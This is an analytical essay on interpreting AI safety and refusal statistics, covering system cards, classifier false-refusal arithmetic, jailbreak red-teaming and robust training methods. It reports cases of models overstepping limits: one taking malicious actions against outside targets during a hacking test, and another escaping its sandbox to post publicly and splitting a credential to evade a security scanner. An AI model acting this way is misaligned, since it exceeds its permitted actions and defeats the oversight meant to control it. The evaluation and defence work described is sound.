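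GPT-6 Astra's test results show why a developer would want to use both ordinary and difficult prompts. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra had about half as many severe flags as its predecessor. Astra's system card also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Astra had to solve difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions against outside targets, such as writing harmful code for an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Other models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed.

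Few users set a model such a task, so the 12% is not a forecast of deployed behaviour. It is also unclear how much Astra's behaviour depended on its frequent suspicion that the environment was fake. But the institute found the problem by deliberately building a situation so rare in everyday coding that a random sample of 54,218 tasks may not have contained a single example.

Stratified sampling, which samples riskier conversations more heavily and then corrects for the imbalance, could extend simulation to somewhat rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest it for future versions. They add that it wouldn't be enough when the danger comes from a new ability or tool, because conversations with an older model may not include any situation where the new model would use it.

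## How to read published refusal rates

Most safety rates that AI developers publish come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't show how often ordinary users get an unsafe response. Many also aren't refusal rates. OpenAI's main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that don't break its policies, whether the model refused or gave a harmless answer. A score of 0.95 means that 5% of responses on that test set were unsafe.

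### From an easy test to a hard one

Until mid-2025, OpenAI's system cards relied on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a perfect score for the agent in six of the eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. The older model o3 did equally well overall, so the test was saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished a safer model from a less safe one.

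OpenAI introduced a harder set in the same card and called it Production Benchmarks (the set that its later cards label Challenging Prompts). The conversations are longer, with several messages from the user. Three of the categories appear in both sets, and the unsafe-response rates look very different:

| Category | ChatGPT agent, standard set | ChatGPT agent, harder set | o3, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
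| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 17.4% | 26.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0% | 14.6% | 22.1% |

The agent beat o3 in all eleven categories of the harder set. Its average unsafe-response rate on that set, with each category weighted equally, is 10.0%, against 17.7% for o3. But someone who compared the agent's 10.0% with o3's near-perfect results on the old set would conclude that the agent, OpenAI's newer product, was much less safe.

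A developer can also make a test harder by deleting the easy prompts. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI took a saturated set of jailbreaks and removed every example that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Suppose an old and a new model both handle 900 of 1,000 prompts safely. The old model fails on 40 of the rest and the new one on 20, so they score 96% and 98%. Without the 900 easy prompts, the same answers give scores of 60% and 80%. The new model is still safer, but its 80% looks much worse than the 96% in the old model's original card.

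The description of the harder set was also easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), like the ChatGPT agent card, describes the conversations as "representative of production data", which sounds like a random sample of what users send. The card's next paragraph explains that OpenAI designed the set to be more challenging. By 2026 the cards used a clearer phrase, "representative of challenging examples from production data", and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

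The GPT-5 card helps readers in other ways. OpenAI separates drops in score that could be noise from those that are statistically significant. For one significant drop, in exploitative sexual content, its researchers read the responses and judged the violations to be of low severity, which the score alone does not show. The card also includes two measurements of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of prompts chosen to provoke it, the sycophancy score of GPT-5's fast version was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The difficult test and the live measurement found similar reductions, although neither shows how common sycophancy still was.

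### What the 2026 cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on the hard set alongside forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. On the hard set, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.2% of the prompts about sexual content, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 5.6%. In ordinary conversations, however, unsafe sexual responses were forecast to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's hard-set rate is roughly 75 times its forecast rate, and a reader who saw only the hard-set results would have missed the predicted increase.

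The increase may be due to chance. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, that rule would flag about one on average. OpenAI also couldn't check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card against what happened, because it had changed its simulation software too much in the meantime.

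OpenAI published its system card for new voice models a day before the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has the plainest warning of any of them. The scores on real users' prompts "are not prevalence weighted", and those on synthetic prompts are "not a guide to safety performance across all production traffic". OpenAI built both sets around its existing voice models' weaknesses. They still disagree about one category:

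| Category | Real prompts, unsafe responses, old → new | Synthetic prompts, unsafe responses, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 26% → 3% | 37% → 3% |
| Mental health | 10% → 10% | 43% → 16% |
| Emotional reliance | 12% → 18% | 28% → 9% |

For emotional reliance, the new model did much better on prompts that OpenAI generated from its written policies and somewhat worse on recorded conversations with real users, though the decline isn't statistically significant. OpenAI suggests the results might differ because real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and users keep steering them, while the synthetic prompts test clear violations that a model can learn to recognise. It adds that failures on the real prompts can be subtler and less severe, so a higher failure rate there doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

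In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning level offered, because that level covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. The safety scores in the card for that update therefore come from very hard prompts run at the most common setting, and they don't show how the model responds to the same prompts when it reasons for longer.

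The August card also reports two conflicting results, and OpenAI hadn't yet explained the difference. In simulated conversations with difficult users, the share of unsafe messages about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, but online experiments with real users showed no increase. Either the simulated users put the model in situations that rarely occur, or the experiments were too small to detect an increase in something so uncommon. The second possibility is more worrying, and the card doesn't include the numbers that would help rule it out.

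For GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI again used prompts that earlier models had answered badly. It used the same kind of prompts in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, as reported in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Astra card's section on model safety has no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use like the one in the GPT-5.6 card, but the card reports confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks. It also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, which shows whether a model became safer just by refusing more. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both measures.

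The jailbreak comparison in that card favours Astra for a reason unrelated to its safety. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. A newer model can look better on any test set built from older models' failures just because its own weaknesses are elsewhere. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data, which reduced the separate problem of training on the test.

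Anthropic and Google report in other formats. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly and the share of benign requests it refused, both with margins of error. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model took unwanted actions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure is frequency-weighted, but it measures the model's own overreach, so it can't be compared with a score for harmful requests.

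Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, also from November 2025, lists only the change from the previous model on each automated safety test, including one for unjustified refusals. Readers therefore can't tell what the actual rates are. A fall of ten percentage points in violations could be from 12% to 2% or from 60% to 50%.

### One model with refusal rates of 5%, 35% and 100%

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass some requests, mainly on cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers got very different results. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. The testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all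 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

All three figures can be right, because most people's sessions don't involve biology or hacking, whereas the testers' questions often did. A biologist who read "less than 5%" as her own chance of a refusal would greatly underestimate it.

A published rate also depends on whether it counts messages or sessions. If each message had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a safeguard, a session of 20 messages would have about a 5% chance of triggering one, and a developer could truthfully publish either number.

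Testers also had to decide whether an answer from the weaker model was a refusal. Vals AI published one set of scores that included these answers and another that counted each one as a failure. Artificial Analysis included them in a single blended score. The substitution may hardly matter to a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but the weaker model's answer is little evidence of whether Fable 5 itself would give dangerous help.

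Refusal rates can vary just as much with which safeguards are active during testing. OpenAI runs its hard-set tests on the model without the filters that protect the live product, so some of the unsafe responses it counts would never reach a user. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes asking several versions of the model for help with evading screening. An early version with the system's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

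The result for the full system is the one that matters to a ChatGPT user. A worst-case evaluator would also want the result without classifiers, since an attacker may get past them, and the early version had little other protection.

A refusal rate may also rise because the developer has changed which requests count as unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Stricter refusals may be a sensible response to that weakness, but the resulting higher refusal rate on dangerous topics would not mean that the models had become harder to trick.

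### Most blocks can hit harmless users

A filter can look almost perfect in a test and still block mostly harmless users in practice. Suppose it blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it blocks 950 harmful requests and five harmless ones, so 99.5% of its blocks are correct.

If the filter then screens a million real requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, it still catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones, but it also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 84% of the blocked requests are now harmless, although the filter hasn't changed.

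In general, the share of blocks that are false refusals is

f(1 − p) / [dp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the prevalence of harmful requests, d the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. With the same filter, the results are:

| Harmful share of requests | Share of blocks that hit harmless users | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
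| 50% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 34% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 84% | 5.3 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 53 |

The rarer the harm, the more harmless questions a filter blocks for each harmful one, and the harms that most concern worst-case evaluators are the rarest. Blocking 53 harmless questions for each harmful one may be acceptable if the filter is stopping help with a nerve agent and absurd if it is stopping rude poems. The overall false-refusal rate would be 0.5% in both cases, so frequency weighting makes the filter's burden on users look small even when almost every block is a mistake. False refusals also fall unevenly across users. If they all hit the 1% of users who work in chemistry or biology, half of those users' requests would fail.

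A count of blocks reveals little by itself. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model. Because the blocked activity is only "potentially" harmful, the figure may include legitimate work. It would support a much stronger claim about safety if most of the extra blocks stopped attackers than if most of them stopped system administrators.

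### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented attempt to measure both sides of this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to write many example requests and answers based on the list, then trained two filters on them. One filter checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

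Anthropic first invited outside experts to attack an early version. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The researchers then built a version with fewer false refusals and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of expert attacks were on the earlier version, so it would be wrong to quote them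 alongside the 0.38-point increase as the performance of one system.

In a public test of the newer design in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours over about a week trying to break it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% success rate on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how long this takes. A worst-case evaluator would learn more from the hours of skilled effort needed for a success, while a frequency-weighted evaluator would learn more from the increase in refusals.

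*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which takes much less compute to run. A simple detector reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.05%, about an eighth of the increase from the earlier system. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

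This is a large improvement for harmless users. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The public test produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If the newer system were no stronger and its attackers no more skilled, there would still be about a 63% chance of seeing no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

Even a false refusal rate of 0.05% can mean that nearly all blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 seeks help with a mass-casualty weapon, and the classifiers block 95% of those and 0.05% of harmless requests, then a million requests produce about 500 false refusals and nine or ten correct ones. About 98% of the blocked requests are therefore harmless. Many people would accept that for weapons of this kind, but the decision depends on how severe the harm is, which refusal rates don't measure.

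### What social media platforms learned to report

Social media companies faced a similar choice of metric earlier. They used to publish how many posts they removed, a number that can rise because people post more forbidden material or because the company gets better at finding it. Facebook and YouTube then added prevalence measures, which estimate how often users see violating content. Reviewers check the content in a sample of views, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees.

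Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020. YouTube estimated that all violating videos made up 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the fourth quarter. These rates are fully frequency-weighted, and AI developers publish few equivalents. They are also a better measure of enforcement than a count of removals, because they include views of a post before the company deleted it.

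A rare and terrible event barely changes a prevalence rate. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The company said that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. On a platform with 10 billion views a day, a round number for illustration, that is 0.00004% of the day's views. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours, most of them as people tried to upload them. Those blocked uploads had no views, so they don't count toward a prevalence rate. For some of its rarest categories, such as terrorism, Facebook could give only an upper limit of about five views in 10,000, because its samples contained too few cases for an estimate.

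Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, made a related criticism to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. He contrasted the company's low prevalence figures with an internal survey of Instagram users, in which about one in eight of those under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. An advance in a private message has one viewer and may not break any written rule, so such advances can be very common and still barely affect a prevalence figure based on billions of views. The survey measured the share of users who reported the experience, which the prevalence figures leave out. Because it counted people and relied on their own judgment of what had happened, it isn't a direct check on those figures.

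A rate calculated as a share of chatbot responses does not account for how severe the failures are or whether they are concentrated among a few users. If one teenager received fifty bad answers, the average would hardly change. Developers could partly fix this by also reporting the share of users affected and listing the most severe failures individually, regardless of how often they occur.

### What a published rate needs

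A reader can interpret a refusal rate or an unsafe-response rate only with some details of how the developer produced it:

- The sampling rule, meaning where the prompts came from and how the developer chose them. If it picked the failures of an earlier model, it should name the model.
- The weight of each category in any total, and the results for each category separately.
- The grader, its instructions, and its error rates on both safe and unsafe responses. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI traced some of a model's apparent failures on jailbreaks to the grader.
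- The number of attempts, and whether one failure in several counts as a failure.
- The number of prompts and a confidence interval.
- The version tested, including its reasoning setting and any filters, and a matching rate for harmless requests.

The number of attempts an attacker is allowed can greatly change how safe a model looks. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's figure would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The developer could then use the same data to advertise that Astra resists 99.4% of single attempts, or that it withstands all 15 attempts in 91.5% of scenarios.

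Confidence intervals matter most for small categories. The extremism scores in OpenAI's July and August cards for GPT-5.6 are all rounded multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the hard set has 53 extremism prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 0.962 would then mean 51 safe responses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 99%. GPT-5.5's 0.925 would mean 49, so the apparent improvement of almost four percentage points would be a difference of two safe responses.

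## What each weighting means for safety training

Developers use safety scores to decide what to fix, so the weights in a score affect what they train the model to do. Suppose the developer of model A, from the opening example, has time for one more project before release. It can cut the failure rate on catastrophic requests from 30% to 20%, or the failure rate on mild requests from 2% to 1%. Mild requests make up 90% of harmful requests and have a severity of 1, so the mild project lowers the expected harm per request by 0.009. Catastrophic requests make up 0.01% and have a severity of s, so the catastrophic project lowers it by 0.00001 × s. That reduction is 0.1 if s is 10,000 and 0.001 if s is 100. The two projects reduce expected harm equally when s is 900.

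A developer who tracks only the prevalence-weighted unsafe-response rate would choose the mild project whatever the value of s, because it lowers that rate by 0.9 percentage points and the catastrophic project lowers it by 0.001. If the three categories have equal weights, the catastrophic project lowers the rate more, by 3.3 points compared with 0.3 for the mild project.

### How weights get into a training run

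The weighting affects safety training most directly through the choice of training prompts. If a developer draws 100,000 harmful requests at random from logs like model A's, about ten of them will be catastrophic. The model then gets plenty of practice at declining requests for insults, but almost none at declining requests that could lead to deaths.

Developers can also apply weights through the reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A very helpful answer (0.9) with a minor violation (0.5) scores 0.45, which is lower than the 0.6 for a fairly helpful answer (0.6) with no violation (1).

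This reward accounts for severity only within a narrow range. Severe violations and definite ones both get a safety score of zero, so a clear violation of moderate severity can get the same score as instructions for a weapon. The scale can't represent a severity of 10,000. A developer who thinks that number is right has to account for it another way, for example by training on many more catastrophic prompts than users send.

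OpenAI compared this approach with ordinary refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. They also found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were about equally safe and the new one was more helpful. The new approach also taught the model to give partial answers, so the graded penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

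The release target is a third way the weighting affects safety training. If the developer requires an overall unsafe-response rate below 2.5%, model A passes at 2.0% and the developer doesn't have to improve its responses to catastrophic requests. If no category may exceed 5%, the developer can't release model A until its 30% rate on catastrophic requests falls to 5% or less.

### Average loss, worst-group loss and mixtures

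Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how bad its outputs are. Standard training minimises the average:

minimise over θ: p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + … + pₙLₙ(θ)

For example, L₉ would be the average loss on group 9, and p₉ would be that group's share of the training data. Weighting each group's loss by its share is frequency weighting if the data match real use.

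Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₙ(θ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to do this. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to one. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss, ℓ.
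2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a fixed step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the model learns more from them. For example, the losses could be model A's failure rates of 2%, 2% and 30%, with equal starting weights. If η is 1 and training draws each group ten times without reducing any of the losses, the catastrophic group's weight rises from 33% to 89%.

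The group DRO objective does not account for severity. Model B fails on 6% of mild requests and 1% of catastrophic ones, so group DRO would concentrate training on the mild ones. A developer who wants to prevent catastrophes would have to multiply each group's loss by its severity before taking the largest.

A developer can also mix the two objectives. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) shift weight towards the worst groups but subtract a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With no penalty, this is group DRO, and with a very large one, every group counts equally. If the penalty instead measured the distance from each group's prevalence, a developer could adjust its size to move gradually between frequency weighting and worst-case weighting. Cao and colleagues prove their guarantees for a single artificial neuron, so the guarantees are little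 evidence of how this would work in a language model.

Conditional value at risk, which averages the worst few percent of cases, can also be a training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that maximises the average reward of the worst answers to each prompt. This helps when a common prompt occasionally gets a terrible answer, but not when a prompt is so rare that it never appears in training.

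### The worst-group method needs good labels and enough examples

Large neural networks can memorise their training data, which makes group DRO less effective. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrities, where blond men made up less than 1% of the examples. With the usual settings, standard training and group DRO both reached about 95% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Both had fitted almost every training photo, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and changing the groups' weights made no difference.

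Group DRO worked once the researchers limited how closely the network could fit its training data. Its accuracy on the worst group was then 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for standard training with the same limit. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%.

Very small groups remained a problem even with the limit in place. In a test with bird photos, the smallest group had 56 training examples, and accuracy for that group was 15.4 points lower on new photos than on the training photos, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Ten catastrophic requests would give a language model even fewer examples to learn from, and it might learn to refuse only those ten wordings while still answering other catastrophic requests.

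Sampling rare groups more often isn't a reliable substitute for group DRO. On a language task, sampling equally from each group gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

The method also requires a group label for every training example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group contains many wrong answers, the model may overfit to them. Suppose a classifier mislabels questions about vaccines as weapons requests, and the training data pair them with refusals. The model keeps getting these examples "wrong", so the group's weight rises and training pushes the model harder towards refusing vaccine questions. Sagawa and colleagues found that somewhat imperfect groups can still work, but a kind of harm that nobody has listed has no group.

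More recent robust methods for language models mostly address problems other than rare, severe misuse. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *TPO* (2026) both instead present methods for keeping a model useful when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data.

### Rare answers disappear from training before they disappear from use

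Average-reward training has another weakness, even on common prompts. It directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers, so it gets fewer corrections. A bad answer that the model gives once in a million responses may never come up in training but still reach users.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to look for the bad answers that the first was still most likely to give, then lowered the probability of those answers while continuing to train for average reward. In their simplest experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. With standard training,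 that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. The new method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

The researchers also got a better trade-off between average reward and very bad answers with two chatbots, the larger of which had about a billion parameters. They don't know whether this would hold for much larger models. A well-trained model fails so rarely that the second model may have little to learn from. The method also produces a model that specialises in harmful answers, and somebody could steal that model.

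### What happened when researchers changed the training data

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) was an early public attempt to combine real logs with synthetic prompts. The researchers collected about 17,000 jailbreak prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in them, which came to about 5,700 after merging duplicates. Language models then applied random combinations of these tactics to machine-written harmful requests. The tactics came from users, but the researchers chose the harms, so the data didn't reflect how often people ask for each one.

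The dataset also contains harmless requests, some of them written to look like jailbreaks. The team trained Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of the collection:

| Safety data added | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
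| Harmful requests only, plain and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. Training only on harmful requests stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. Adding harmless examples almost eliminated these refusals. The test jailbreaks came from the same process as those in the training data, which inflates the result. On a separate set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, the model trained on all the data still failed 14% of the time.

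In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) asked which jailbreaks are most worth training on. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 WildTeaming jailbreaks and kept the prompts that succeeded sometimes but not always. They trained the model on either the half that succeeded most often or a random half (1,194 prompts each for Llama-3-8B). Each prompt was paired with one of the model's own safe responses. In two further versions, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled the jailbreaks.

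| Training of Llama-3-8B | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

This time the look-alikes only partly solved the problem. With them included, training on the hardest half prevented 2.8 more successful jailbreaks per hundred attempts than training on a random half, but it also caused 19 more refusals per hundred harmless look-alikes. If jailbreak attempts and look-alikes were equally common in real use, there would be about seven extra false refusals for each extra jailbreak prevented, or about 68 if look-alikes were ten times as common. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful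 the information or help obtained through the jailbreaks is, which the experiment didn't measure. It classed prompts as "hard" if they often succeeded, so a hard prompt may ask for something fairly mild.

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed the same trade-off. After training on its hardest half plus look-alikes, 3.4% of jailbreaks succeeded and the model refused 66.2% of look-alikes. For a random half, the figures were 6.8% and 52.4%.

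Training a model to refuse requests on a single topic can make it refuse much more widely. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using about 40,000 machine-written prompts. Its average unsafe-response rate fell from 26.26% to 0.14% on three general benchmarks, which cover many other subjects. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Those prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process, so the model seems to have learned to refuse anything that sounded suspicious.

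Training on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, gave much better results. On new pairs, it reduced refusals of the harmless prompt from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Worst-case training can therefore avoid the damage, but it needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. A random sample of traffic would contain few of these for a rare subject.

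Studies that train on ordinary conversations mostly measure usefulness. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports improvements in personalisation and reasoning and leaves safer reward models to future work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better instruction-following, but warns that its method doesn't by itself distinguish harmless from adversarial feedback. Users who keep rewarding rule-breaking answers could teach the model to give more of them.

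No published experiment seems to compare logged user failures with red-team prompts by training the same model on equal amounts of each. Gupta and colleagues come closest, but both halves of their comparison use synthetic jailbreaks. So it is still only a reasonable guess that training on logs does more for ordinary users and training on red-team prompts does more against skilled attackers.

### Tests built from real failures

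A developer can also use logs to find failures and then write difficult tests around them. This makes sense when testers don't anticipate what users will do. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) describes teachers who built their own classroom chatbots. Their tests covered 91% of the kinds of intended use that came up later, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave students the answer, its instructions already forbade it. The paper recommends one test conversation for each adversarial category found in the logs. Real use then determines which categories are in the test, but each counts equally, however often it occurred.

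OpenAI did something similar for conversations about mental health, and chose test examples likely to produce bad responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Failures on these hard tests therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that failures fell by 65% to 80% in real traffic.

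In this case, large gains on hard examples accompanied large gains in ordinary use. But the update also sent sensitive conversations to safer models, so better training may explain only part of the improvement.

OpenAI applied the idea to agents in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that the existing tests hadn't covered. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

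OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into adversarial evaluations. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment, but gives no figure. The effect of the evaluations is hard to isolate because OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. In a replay of a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

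These incidents involve a model overstepping its instructions rather than users making harmful requests, but the same approach could work for misuse that a developer detects. It misses catastrophes that haven't happened yet and attackers nobody has caught, so it can't replace tests that experts design from scratch.

### Leaving severe misuse to outside safeguards

One could argue that a model's own refusals are the wrong way to prevent rare, severe misuse. A developer could instead train the model mainly for ordinary use and rely on separate classifiers, account checks and access limits to stop the few dangerous users.

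If a filter blocks 95% of catastrophic requests before they reach model A, then with s = 10,000 it lowers the expected harm per request by 0.285, nearly three times as much as cutting the model's failure rate from 30% to 20%. With the filter in place, that training project would lower expected harm by only another 0.005, so the mild project, which lowers it by 0.009, now comes first. A good enough filter can therefore justify frequency-weighted training even for a developer who puts a very high value on preventing catastrophes.

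Experimental evidence supports using separate monitors. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested one on conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal over several messages. The monitor reduced harmful completions from 86.36% to 9.85% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.39% to 0.76% for GPT-5-mini. In the malicious conversations with GPT-5-mini, it intervened on about 27% of turns, compared with about 95% for a monitor that relied on prompting alone.

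Filters are also easier to adjust. A developer can change a filter's threshold in an afternoon without affecting how the model writes code or poems. The false refusals can be few, as with Anthropic's newer classifiers, which refused 0.05% of production traffic. (That isn't comparable with the 49% in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, since harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks are a small part of traffic.)

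Account checks can limit how often someone tries, which neither a filter nor a refusal can do. If 5% of catastrophic requests get past the filter and model A answers 30% of those, each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. Someone with 50 independent attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance is about 7%.

However, these figures hold only if the filter and the model fail independently. A cleverly disguised request may get past both. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the model, the remaining expected harm is 0.05, instead of 0.015 under independence. Training the model on severe requests is most useful against those disguises, so developers should test the model on requests that their filters miss.

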